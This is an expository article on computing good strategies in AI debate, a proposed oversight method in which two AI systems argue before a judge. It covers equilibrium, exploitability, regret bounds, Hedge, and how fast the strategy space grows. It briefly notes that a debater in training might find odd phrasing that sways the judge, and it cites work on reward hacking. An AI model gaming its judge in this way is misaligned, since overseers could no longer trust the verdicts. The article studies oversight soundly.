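# Computing good strategies in large sequential games such as AI debate

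## Debate as a game, and the terms used to describe good play

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human overseers cannot settle alone. Two systems argue in front of a judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Formally, this is a two-player game with sequential moves, like chess or Go, so we can use game theory to ask what good play is, whether it exists, and whether anyone can compute it. Computing it is the hard part, because the number of possible debates grows so fast with their length that textbook methods become infeasible.

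### The protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the game. In its simplest form, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction along the lines of "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". Each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

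Debate is meant to extend human judgement to answers that people cannot check directly. A novice at Go cannot tell whether a master's move was good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two masters. The hope is that a person can likewise judge an argument about such an answer. If honest argument wins under good play, training a system to win also trains it to be honest, but it is disputed whether honest argument does win and how much work that takes. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running the debate, since that answer is what the user wanted.

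A debate follows a single path through a branching tree of points and counterpoints, although the reason an answer is right may lie in the whole tree. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, not the others the debaters might have pursued, such as beaches, summer temperatures or Hawaii.

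Newer versions keep this basic structure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts, and the judge is a weaker language model that stays fixed during training.

### Plays, strategies and the strategy matrix

Suppose the holiday debate stops after two statements. Alice names Alaska or Bali. Bob hears her and replies either "the other place is warmer" or "your passport will not arrive in time". The traveller is American, so the passport matters only for Bali. The judge picks Bob as the winner if his objection is true and relevant, and otherwise picks Alice. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

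A *play* is one complete sequence of moves. For example, Bob wins the play in which Alice says "Alaska" and he replies "the other place is warmer". A *decision point* is a situation in which a player must move. Alice has one at the start, and Bob has two, one after hearing "Alaska" and one after hearing "Bali".

A *pure strategy* is a complete plan that names one move for every decision point the player could face, including those that never come up. "Say that the other place is warmer" is therefore a move and not yet a strategy for Bob. "Say that the other place is warmer if she names Alaska, and bring up the passport if she names Bali" is a strategy. The *strategy matrix*, which textbooks call the normal form, has one row for each of Alice's pure strategies and one column for each of Bob's; N will stand for the number of rows. Here it is for the two-statement debate, with Alice's payoffs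 as the entries:

| Alice's answer | Bob: "warmer" to either | Bob: "warmer" to Alaska, "passport" to Bali | Bob: "passport" to Alaska, "warmer" to Bali | Bob: "passport" to either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Bali | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Each column of the matrix is a plan for responding, so the columns capture the timing, and the matrix has no separate record of who spoke first. One can rewrite a debate with any number of rounds this way, though *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) notes that the matrix may be far larger than the original debate.

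A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. If Alice always says "Alaska", Bob has two best responses, which differ only in what he would have said about Bali. His second column is a best response to anything Alice does.

Players may also randomise, and there are two ways to describe how. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, so Bob draws a complete plan before the debate begins and follows it. A *policy* gives probabilities over moves at each decision point, so Bob draws his move after hearing Alice. A language model in a debate is a policy, since it takes the transcript so far and produces a distribution over what to say next. A player who remembers everything it has seen and done can achieve the same results with either a mixed strategy or a policy.

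Randomising can help only against an opponent who can adapt. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, each pure strategy has some expected payoff, and a mixture earns a weighted average of those payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. So some pure strategy is always a best response.

### Perfect and imperfect information

A game has *perfect information* if players move one at a time and the player to move always knows everything that has happened so far. Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), compares three kinds of chess to illustrate this. Ordinary chess has perfect information, but it loses this property if some squares hide the opponent's pieces or if both sides move simultaneously.

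A debate in which both sides read the whole transcript and speak in turn is the same kind of game as ordinary chess, and an optimal strategy in such a game need not randomise. The last speaker can choose the statement most likely to win over the judge, because each statement has a definite chance of winning even if the judge is erratic. The speaker before that can therefore work out what each available statement leads to and choose the best, and so on back to the opening. At each decision point, some single move is at least as good as every other. In the holiday debate, this reasoning leads Bob to choose his second column, and he wins every time, even if he announces the plan in advance.

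Now make Bob write down his objection before he hears Alice's answer. The positions after "Alaska" and after "Bali" are then indistinguishable to him, and positions that a player cannot tell apart form a single decision point, known as an *information set*. He can no longer tailor the reply, so the two middle columns disappear:

| Alice's answer | Bob: "warmer" | Bob: "passport" |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | −1 | +1 |
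| Bali | +1 | −1 |

Alice wins if she can predict Bob's objection, and Bob wins if he can predict her answer, so both have reason to choose at random.

Real debate protocols can have perfect or imperfect information. Irving and colleagues consider simultaneous statements as a way to remove any advantage of speaking first or second, but note that general equilibria (defined below) then replace straightforward optimal play. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) splits the game into two phases. The debaters choose answers simultaneously, then take turns arguing. With the question, the facts and both answers fixed, the arguing phase has perfect information, so one can compute its value to each side and enter it in a matrix with one row and one column per answer. Choosing answers is then a small simultaneous game whose payoffs come from the sequential one. The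 arguing phase has perfect information only if both debaters know the same facts about the world. If the question is which restaurant someone would enjoy, each debater may have seen different evidence about that person's tastes, and then the arguing phase has imperfect information too, as poker does.

Private reasoning can also make a debate resemble a game of imperfect information. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, the debaters reason before they speak, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. This does not affect whether the game formally has perfect information, because the verdict depends only on the visible statements. But a debater with limited computing power cannot work out everything that follows from a transcript, so not knowing what the opponent is thinking is like not seeing part of the board. Irving and colleagues give this as one reason to speak of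 equilibria even when the rules provide perfect information. As a remedy, they suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations.

### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and exploitability

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if the two payoffs add up to zero in every play, so that whatever one player gains the other loses. Debate payoffs often add up to one instead. In the protocol of Kenton and colleagues the judge votes eight times, Alice receives the fraction r of votes in her favour, and Bob receives 1 − r. Subtracting a half from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without altering anybody's incentives. (Their debaters also pay a penalty for exceeding a word limit, which falls on one side only, so strictly speaking the total is not quite constant.)

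Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows a fixed sequence of moves, such as always choosing rock, loses every round once the opponent knows the sequence and plays to beat it. A player who chooses each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent.

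An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing uniformly at random. Equilibrium is worth pursuing in zero-sum games because the equilibrium strategies are exactly the *minimax* strategies, those that do best against the toughest possible opponent. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) explains the theorem by supposing that one player must announce a mixed strategy before the other responds. Under the theorem, the player who announces first loses nothing by doing so. The payoff that player can guarantee is the same in either order, and it is called the *value* of the game.

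By the theorem, it does not matter which player reveals their complete strategy first, as long as the rules of the game are fixed. The order of speaking in a debate can still matter a great deal. For example, the holiday debate has value −1 to Alice if Bob hears her before replying, and 0 if he does not.

Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value, so if the players have found different equilibria, each can play their strategy from the one they found and lose nothing by the mismatch. This guarantee fails outside two-player zero-sum games, which is a large part of why the designers of debate keep it strictly adversarial. The guarantee also gives them a clear way to test a design. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium of its game, the debater who answers the question gets almost all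 questions right.

Actual debaters will not be at equilibrium, so we need a measure of how far off they are. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it, compared with the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock has exploitability 1. Choosing rock with probability 0.4 and the other two with probability 0.3 each has exploitability 0.1, since an opponent who always picks paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) follows the usual convention for a pair of strategies, which is to average the two players' exploitabilities.

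Exploitability is a rather harsh measure because it counts only the worst case. Schmid points out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on move one. Likewise, a debater who argues very well but always loses to one particular trick is as exploitable as a debater who always loses. A strategy with zero exploitability also need not win by much, even against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability has zero exploitability, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

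### Regret, and why low regret leads to equilibrium

One way players might arrive at an equilibrium is to play repeatedly and keep track of how well they have done. *External regret* is how much more a player would have scored with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Suppose Alice plays rock three times while Bob plays paper, paper, scissors. She scores −1, −1 and +1, for a total of −1. Her best fixed strategy, scissors every round, would have scored +2, so her external regret is 3, or an average of 1 per round.

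The comparison is with a *fixed* strategy because switching strategies each round with the benefit of hindsight is an impossible standard to match. If the opponent's moves are coin tosses, the best sequence in hindsight does very well, but no method could have found it in advance. In a debate, a fixed strategy is a complete plan that may prescribe different replies to different statements, so the benchmark is more demanding than the word "fixed" suggests.

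In a zero-sum game, if both players have average external regret at most e, their average strategies are within 2e of equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain more than 2e by deviating. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) credits this result, which has a short proof, to Freund and Schapire (1999).

Write u(x, y) for Alice's expected payoff when she plays the mixed strategy x and Bob plays y; Bob's payoff is −u(x, y). Let X and Y be the averages of the strategies that Alice and Bob used over all rounds, and let v be Alice's average payoff per round. A fixed strategy x, played in every round against what Bob actually did, would have earned Alice u(x, Y) on average, because expected payoffs are linear in Bob's probabilities. So the two regret bounds amount to this:

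- for every x, u(x, Y) ≤ v + e (Alice's regret is at most e);
- for every y, u(X, y) ≥ v − e (Bob's regret is at most e).

Setting y = Y in the second line shows that Alice gets at least v − e when the two average strategies play each other. By the first line, no strategy gets her more than v + e against Y, so she gains at most 2e by deviating. Similarly, setting x = X in the first line shows that Bob concedes at most v + e when the averages play each other. By the second line, no strategy lets him concede less than v − e against X, so he also gains at most 2e by deviating. This completes the proof.

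Because the game is zero-sum, Bob's losses are Alice's gains, so the same number v appears in both lines, which bound it from either side. They also show that v is within e of the value of the game and that the exploitability of the pair, averaged over the two players, is at most e. A small departure from zero-sum weakens the equilibrium guarantee only slightly. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) proves that if the payoffs always add up to within d of zero, the average strategies are within 2(e + d) of equilibrium, so a small one-sided word-limit penalty would be tolerable.

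The theorem applies to the players' average strategies, not to the strategies they use in the final round, which may still be highly exploitable. The safe way to average strategies in a sequential game is to draw one of the past strategies at random before the game starts and follow it to the end. Averaging the move probabilities separately at each decision point gives a different strategy, which the theorem does not cover. In an example from Schmid, one policy reaches a certain position with probability 0.64 and another reaches it with probability 0.04, against an opponent who steers towards it. An even mixture of the two should reach it with probability 0.34, but the policy averaged position by position reaches it with probability only 0.25.

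## How the numbers of plays and strategies grow with the length of a game

The link between low regret and equilibrium holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game, so it covers any zero-sum debate with a length limit. But using it requires the players to choose repeatedly among their strategies, and the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the debate, while the number of possible transcripts grows only exponentially.

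### Plays, decision points and plans

Suppose a debate lasts n turns, the speaker chooses one of b statements at every turn, and both sides read the whole transcript. Each turn multiplies the number of possible transcripts by b, so there are b^n plays.

Before turn k there are b^(k−1) possible transcripts. The speaker can tell them apart, so each is a separate decision point. A speaks on odd-numbered turns and therefore has 1 + b^2 + b^4 + … decision points, while B has b + b^3 + b^5 + …. If n is even, A's total is (b^n − 1)/(b^2 − 1), and B's is b times as large.

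A pure strategy specifies a move for each of these points. *Game Theory Through Examples* (2014) suggests writing it as a word whose kth letter is the move at the player's kth decision point. Any combination of letters is a valid strategy, so the number of strategies is the product of the numbers of moves available at the player's decision points. With b moves at each of D decision points, there are b^D strategies, a formula that *Computing Strong Game-Theoretic Strategies in Jotto* (2011) gives for sequential games in general. Since D grows exponentially with n, the number of strategies is doubly exponential in n.

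A debate with four turns, in the order A, B, A, B, and two possible statements per turn has 2^4 = 16 plays. A decides once at the start and once after each of the four possible opening exchanges, which makes 5 decision points. B decides after each of A's two possible openings and after each of the eight possible three-statement transcripts, which makes 10. A strategy specifies a statement for every decision point, so A has 2^5 = 32 strategies and B has 2^10 = 1,024.

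The strategy matrix for this tiny debate has 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 cells, and each cell holds the result of one of only 16 plays. Each play uses two letters of A's word and two of B's. The other eleven letters can be anything, so the result of each play appears in 2^11 = 2,048 cells.

Longer debates make the repetition much worse:

| Turns | Plays | Decision points, A | Decision points, B | Pure strategies, A | Pure strategies, B |
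|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 64 | 21 | 42 | about 2.1 million | about 4.4 trillion |
| 8 | 256 | 85 | 170 | about 3.9 × 10^25 | about 1.5 × 10^51 |

Adding two turns multiplies the number of plays by four. It also multiplies the number of decision points by roughly four, which raises the number of strategies to roughly its fourth power. With six turns, a person could still read all 64 transcripts in an afternoon, but the matrix has 2^63 cells, about nine quintillion.

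The two ways of randomising differ in size for the same reason. A mixed strategy for B in the four-turn debate assigns a probability to each of 1,024 words. A policy needs one probability at each of 10 decision points, since B chooses between two statements there and the second gets the remaining probability.

Hiding information reduces the number of decision points and strategies, because positions that a player cannot tell apart share a decision point. If A and B speak simultaneously in each of two rounds, there are still 16 plays, but each side has only 5 decision points (one in the first round and four in the second) and 32 strategies. Adding rounds still produces the same kind of growth.

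Exponential growth in the number of plays is also what makes debate attractive. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2^1000. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If she is lying about the whole, she must be lying about at least one of the halves, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after about a thousand exchanges they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge tests only this number, although the debate could have ended at any of 2^1000. Without exponentially many possible debates, the protocol could not settle questions so far beyond what the judge can check directly.

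### Leaving out choices that can never come up

Some letters in a five-letter word for A have no effect on play. If A plans to open with the first statement, it doesn't matter what A would have said after opening with the second. *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games* (2012) replaces such letters with a "don't care" symbol and treats words that become identical as one *reduced strategy*.

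In the four-turn debate, A picks one of two openings and then a follow-up to each of B's two possible replies, so A has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 reduced strategies. B must prepare for both openings. For each opening, B picks a reply and then a closing statement for each of A's two possible follow-ups, which also gives 8 options. B makes these choices independently for the two openings, so B has 8 × 8 = 64 reduced strategies. Using reduced strategies shrinks the matrix from 32,768 cells to 8 × 64 = 512.

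How much this saves depends on the shape of the tree. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes a program for analysing games, gives an example where the saving is modest. One player has four opening moves, only one of which leads to a later choice between two moves. The full count is 4 × 2 = 8 strategies, and the reduced count is 5 because the later choice is irrelevant after the other three openings. The other player's count falls from 16 to 12.

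Reduced strategies are much shorter in a regular debate, because only B's replies now multiply the number of letters that A has to fill in. With an even number of turns n, A's reduced word has 1 + b + b^2 + … letters, with one term for each of A's n/2 turns, so its length grows like b^(n/2) instead of b^n. With eight turns and two possible statements at each, A has 32,768 reduced strategies and B has about 1.07 billion, far fewer than in the table above.

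But the count is still doubly exponential, and at twelve turns B's reduced word already has 126 letters. Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, prove a general bound of the same form. If the largest number of moves at any decision point is *m* and the longest reduced word has *L* letters, there are at most *m*<sup>*L*+1</sup> reduced strategies. *Game of Thought* (2026), which applies game theory to language models that ask questions to gather information, also notes that the reduced count can be exponential in the number of information sets.

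### The sizes of games that researchers use as benchmarks

Rudolph and colleagues published the sizes of five imperfect-information games that they chose for testing learning algorithms. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is noughts and crosses in which neither player sees where the other has moved. Dark Hex hides moves in the same way in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn instead of trying again. In Liar's Dice, two players roll dice privately and take turns bidding on what all the dice show together.

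| Game | States | Information sets |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 235.93 million | 15.73 million |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.93 billion | 5.99 million |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.12 billion | 23.31 million |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 board | 19.12 billion | 6.07 million |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 board | 29.31 billion | 27.33 million |

Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has over 3,000 states for every information set, because many positions look the same to the player to move. Even so, if one player had half of the 5.99 million information sets and only two moves at each, that player would have about 2^3,000,000 pure strategies, a number with some 900,000 digits. The software of Rudolph and colleagues can still compute exact exploitability in these games in roughly 30 to 90 seconds, because it never lists the strategies.

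The same gap appears in *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026), which studies a contest between a pitcher and a batter that has on the order of 32^6, or about a billion, information sets. The textbook linear program for finding minimax strategies can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its input. But its input is the strategy matrix, which is exponentially larger than the game tree, so this guarantee is of no practical use here.

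Even a short debate can reach the size of these benchmarks. With only fifty statements to choose from at each turn, far fewer than a debater would really have, five turns give about 6.4 million decision points, slightly more than Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has.

### Statements in ordinary language

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a statement is 100 tokens long, there are 50,000^100 possible statements, or about 10^470. This is b, the number of moves available at a single turn.

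In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk on debate as repeated play, Hazan (2023) put the number of strategies at "2^1000 maybe". He added that this might be an underestimate, and that one could instead raise the size of the dictionary to the power of the number of words. A thousand yes-or-no choices can specify 2^1000, or about 10^301, different messages. If any string of tokens is allowed, 65 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 are enough to reach that number.

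Nearly all of those strings are gibberish. We can estimate how many are plausible English from how predictable English is. Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text from the characters before it, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that language models train on essentially the same task. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured a language model's performance on this task and found an average uncertainty of 2.56 nats per token. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) This is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 13 tokens, since e^2.56 is about 13. On this estimate, there are roughly 10^111 plausible statements of 100 tokens, and 2^1000 plausible statements of about 270 tokens.

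The result agrees with Shannon's own estimate of about one bit per character, which implies about 2^1000 plausible English texts of 1,000 characters. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Hazan co-wrote, reports debates of up to five rounds with a limit of 500 characters per turn. Two full turns by one debater therefore total 1,000 characters, which is enough to reach Hazan's figure.

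These numbers are rough. Texts have structure over long distances, which makes later passages more predictable and lowers the count for long statements. But the estimate describes typical English, and a debater doesn't have to write that way. A system in training may well discover that some odd phrase sways the judge, so a count that excludes odd phrases leaves out moves that could matter.

Different sentences can also mean the same thing. Hazan mentions this duplication but says it doesn't matter, because the game is still exponentially large. Suppose each sentence in a statement can express any of M distinct meanings, counting paraphrases as one. A statement of c sentences can then express up to M^c combinations of meanings. Merging paraphrases lowers M, perhaps by a lot, but c stays in the exponent. If nine tenths of the information in a statement were phrasing, 2^1000 possible statements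 would reduce to 2^100 meanings, or about 10^30, which is still far too many to list.

Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, measure language in bits of meaning per clause, ignoring the exact wording. The argument holds as long as this quantity stays above zero as a statement gets longer. If each clause adds one bit of new meaning, the number of possible meanings doubles with every clause.

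Even perfect merging might not help much. The six-turn debate in the earlier table has only two distinct statements per turn, and B still has 4.4 trillion strategies. Chen and colleagues make the more promising observation that, for a given question, only some sentences are relevant enough to earn any reward. A debater could then discard most statements if it could find the relevant ones without searching through the rest.

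### Two meanings of N

Hazan's 2^1000 is a count of sentences. Chen and colleagues count the same way in their formal model, where each player has N = 2^L actions and each action is a sentence of length L. They take L to be in the hundreds or thousands. A strategy in this model is one statement, which a player chooses before hearing the opponent's. The natural logarithm of N is small, at about 0.69L, or about 693 for a thousand-bit statement.

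The logarithm matters because the regret guarantees of many algorithms for repeated play depend on N only through ln N. Typically, the average regret after T rounds is at most about the square root of (ln N)/T, ignoring constants. When ln N is 693, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes about 70,000 rounds. That is a lot of debates, but it is feasible if each round takes little enough computation.

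If B hears A's statement before replying, A still has K strategies, where K is the number of possible statements. But a strategy for B specifies a reply to each of A's K statements, so B has N = K^K strategies. The logarithm of N is K ln K, which is about 7 × 10^303 when K = 2^1000. After a single exchange, the logarithm of N is already larger than the N that Hazan found alarming.

| What one strategy is | N | ln N |
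|---|---|---|
| One statement of 1,000 bits | K = 2^1000 | 693 |
| B's plan for one reply | K^K | 693 × 2^1000 |
| B's reduced plan for two replies | K^(K + K^2) | about 693 × 2^2000 |

Each further exchange multiplies ln N by about K. In general, if a strategy is a plan for replying over several exchanges, ln N equals the number of decision points in the plan times ln b, and the number of decision points grows exponentially with the number of exchanges. A bound on the rounds of play that is logarithmic in N is therefore small when N counts statements, but may be too large to be practical when N counts plans.

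In a smaller sequential game, ln N can be large but manageable. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, no decision point offers more than nine moves, so ln N is at most 5.99 million × ln 9, or about 13 million, for either player. The regret bound that Farina and colleagues prove for sequential games has the same quantity under its square root, written as the size of the largest reduced plan times the logarithm of the number of moves. But in natural-language debate, even the list of decision points is too long to write down.

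*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) defines a game as being of *polynomial type* if each player's number of pure strategies is polynomial in the size of the game's description. The best-known algorithms for correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by deviating from a recommended strategy, rely on this property. Games in which players observe something before they move usually lack it. Treating a debate as a choice among single statements reduces the number of strategies, because they no longer include planned replies, but it also means the debaters can't answer each other.

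## No-regret algorithms and why their cost grows with the strategy matrix

Suppose we accept that restriction and let a strategy be a single statement of 1,000 bits, so N is 2^1000. Standard no-regret algorithms then need a manageable number of rounds, but in every round they do some work for each of the 2^1000 statements, which no computer can do. Both facts are easy to see in *Hedge*, the simplest of these algorithms.

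### Hedge

Hedge gives every pure strategy a weight and shifts weight towards the strategies that would have done well. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The learning rate η controls how quickly the weights change.

1. Before the first round, give each of the N strategies a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each strategy with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Once the opponent has moved, work out what every strategy would have earned, including those that were not played.
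4. Multiply each strategy's weight by exp(η × that payoff), and return to step 2.

*Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) credits the Hedge algorithm to Freund and Schapire. Other authors call it weighted majority or multiplicative weights.

To try it on rock-paper-scissors, count a loss as 0, a tie as ½ and a win as 1, and choose η so that exp(η) = 4. A win then multiplies a weight by 4, a tie by 2 and a loss by 1. If Bob plays paper, paper, scissors, Alice's weights change like this:

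| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Alice's next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Bob plays paper | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 |
| Bob plays paper | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1/21, 4/21, 16/21 |
| Bob plays scissors | 4 | 4 | 32 | 1/10, 1/10, 8/10 |

Alice's expected total over the three rounds is 1.64. Playing scissors every time would have earned her 2.5, so her external regret is 0.86. If she had always played rock, her regret would have been 1.5.

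The regret bound comes from tracking the total weight, which starts at N. In each round the total grows by a factor equal to the average of exp(η × payoff) under Hedge's own probabilities. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, the logarithm of that factor is at most η times Hedge's expected payoff, plus η²/8. Let G be Hedge's total expected payoff over T rounds and B the total for the best fixed strategy. The final total weight is then at most N × exp(ηG + η²T/8). It is also at least exp(ηB), since that is the weight of the best strategy alone. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

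B − G ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the external regret. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms on the right equal, and the bound becomes √((T/2) ln N), the form given in *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm*. The bound holds for every sequence of opponent moves, even if the opponent knows Alice's current probabilities.

### Few rounds, but too much work in each

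Dividing the regret bound by T shows that the average regret is at most e once T reaches (ln N)/(2e²). For N = 2^1000 and e = 0.05, that is about 139,000 rounds, which would take less than two days at one debate per second. If both players use the algorithm for that many rounds, their average strategies are within 0.1 of equilibrium, so neither debater could raise its chance of winning by more than ten percentage points by switching strategies. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) quotes a looser version of the bound from a standard survey, and even that version requires only about 1.1 million rounds.

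Each round takes about 10^301 updates, because steps 3 and 4 treat every strategy separately. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe performed 10^20 updates a second, one round would take about 10^201 seconds. Making the statements one bit longer adds only 139 rounds but doubles the number of updates in each round.

Memory grows in the same way. According to *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space*, a standard implementation needs a number of bits proportional to N log T. Hedge can recompute weights from a record of the opponent's past play instead of storing them, since a statement's weight depends only on what it would have earned so far. But to draw a statement with the right probability, Hedge needs the sum of all the weights, or some substitute for it. Picking statements at random and accepting each with probability proportional to its weight would avoid the sum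 but take far too long, because nearly all statements are gibberish and have low weight.

In a debate, the payoffs in step 3 are also hard to obtain. Each is the judge's verdict on a debate that never took place, in which Alice said something else and Bob said the same thing he said in the real one. Even if the arithmetic took no time, Hedge would need 10^301 verdicts per round.

Reducing the number of rounds further doesn't help. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm whose total regret, under a stricter measure defined below, grows only like (log T)^4 × log N if every player uses it, but its running time per round is still proportional to N.

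The modest number of rounds also depends on treating a strategy as a single statement. If Bob's strategies are instead plans for replying to Alice, Hedge's bound is about 10^306 rounds.

### The linear program

A linear program can find minimax strategies exactly, without repeated play. Alice chooses a probability for each of her rows and a number v. She makes v as large as possible, on the condition that her expected payoff against each of Bob's columns is at least v. In rock-paper-scissors, with the original payoffs of −1, 0 and +1 and probabilities r, p and s, the conditions are:

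- against rock, p − s ≥ v;
- against paper, s − r ≥ v;
- against scissors, r − p ≥ v.

Adding them up gives 0 ≥ 3v, so Alice can't guarantee more than zero. She achieves zero with r = p = s = 1/3.

This program has one unknown per row (plus v) and one condition per column, so it contains every cell of the strategy matrix. With 2^1000 statements on each side, there are about 10^602 cells. Good solvers reach high accuracy with much less computation than Hedge, which needs four times as many rounds to halve its error, but they have to read the whole matrix first. If the opponent plays a pure strategy, Hedge needs only one column per round, for a total of about 139,000 × N cells instead of N².

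The two methods are closely related. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) credits Freund and Schapire (1999) with showing that Hedge can approximately solve any zero-sum game and therefore any linear program. Both methods become impractical in large games because they treat the strategies as an unstructured list.

### The premises of the argument

The case against the standard algorithms has three premises:

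1. The player has N strategies to choose among.
2. The algorithm handles each strategy explicitly.
3. N grows exponentially with the length of the debate, or faster.

The work per round therefore grows at least exponentially with the length of the debate. In each practical alternative, one of the first two premises does not hold.

Algorithms with a best-response oracle avoid handling each strategy explicitly by calling a black box that returns a good strategy. Each call is counted as one step in the analysis, however hard the search inside it is. Methods that work on the game tree also avoid handling each strategy, by tracking regret at each decision point, which is possible because the strategy matrix is so repetitive. Self-play adjusts the parameters of a single policy, so each update changes the policy's behaviour at many decision points at once, but it generally loses the regret guarantee.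 Methods that use small candidate sets consider perhaps a few dozen strategies instead of all N.

The premise about growth is the hardest to reject. Even if a designer limits debaters to two possible statements per turn, one side has 4.4 trillion plans in a six-turn debate, as we saw earlier.

Without some such help, explicit handling is unavoidable if the payoffs can be anything. Suppose one of Alice's N statements wins whatever Bob does and all the others lose. Until Alice tries the winning statement, every payoff she sees is zero, so she has nothing to guide her search, and on average she tries about half of the statements before finding it. To do better, an algorithm has to exploit something about the game.

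### Near-optimal strategies are small but hard to find

An exact minimax strategy may have to use all N pure strategies. Suppose Bob hides a number between 1 and N and Alice wins if she guesses it. Bob's only optimal strategy is to choose uniformly from all N numbers. For N = 2^1000, he could not write down the list. But if he chooses uniformly from twenty numbers, Alice wins at most 5% of the time even if she knows which twenty they are, so his chance of losing is less than 0.05 above the optimum.

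*Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (Lipton and Young, 1994) proves that in any zero-sum game where payoffs span a range of 1 and the opponent has N pure strategies, a player has a strategy within e of optimal that chooses uniformly from a list of about (ln N)/(2e²) pure strategies, possibly with repeats.

In the proof, we draw k pure strategies at random from an optimal mixed strategy and play each with probability 1/k. Against any one opponent strategy, the chance that this sample falls short of the optimum by more than e is at most exp(−2ke²). If k is slightly larger than (ln N)/(2e²), that chance is less than 1/N, so the expected number of opponent strategies against which the sample falls short by more than e is below 1. The actual number is a whole number, so it must be zero for some samples.

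For N = 2^1000 and e = 0.05, the list has about 139,000 entries. If each is a statement of 1,000 bits, the list takes about 17 megabytes. So the list is easy to store in the single-statement game, but the proof doesn't give a practical way to find it, because it starts by sampling from an optimal strategy that we don't have.

The list is exactly as long as the number of rounds Hedge needs, because Hedge can build the list by adding one entry per round. Suppose Alice runs Hedge and Bob answers each of her mixed strategies with a pure best response, the pairing studied in *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm*. Bob's best response holds Alice to at most the value of the game, v, in every round. After (ln N)/(2e²) rounds, her best fixed strategy would have earned at most e per round more than she did. So nothing she could play earns more than v + e against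 an even mixture of Bob's past replies, and this mixture is a short list of the kind Lipton and Young describe. Unlike the sampling proof, this proof shows how to construct the list, but the construction requires Alice to update all N weights and Bob to find about 139,000 best responses.

Storage becomes a problem again in games with planned replies. If Alice has 2^1000 statements and Bob hears her before replying, 139,000 of his plans are still enough, since the length of his list depends on the number of her strategies, not his. But each plan, written out in full, has an entry for each of her 2^1000 statements. A debater therefore needs a compact rule that generates the replies, such as a language model.

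### Games with a short description

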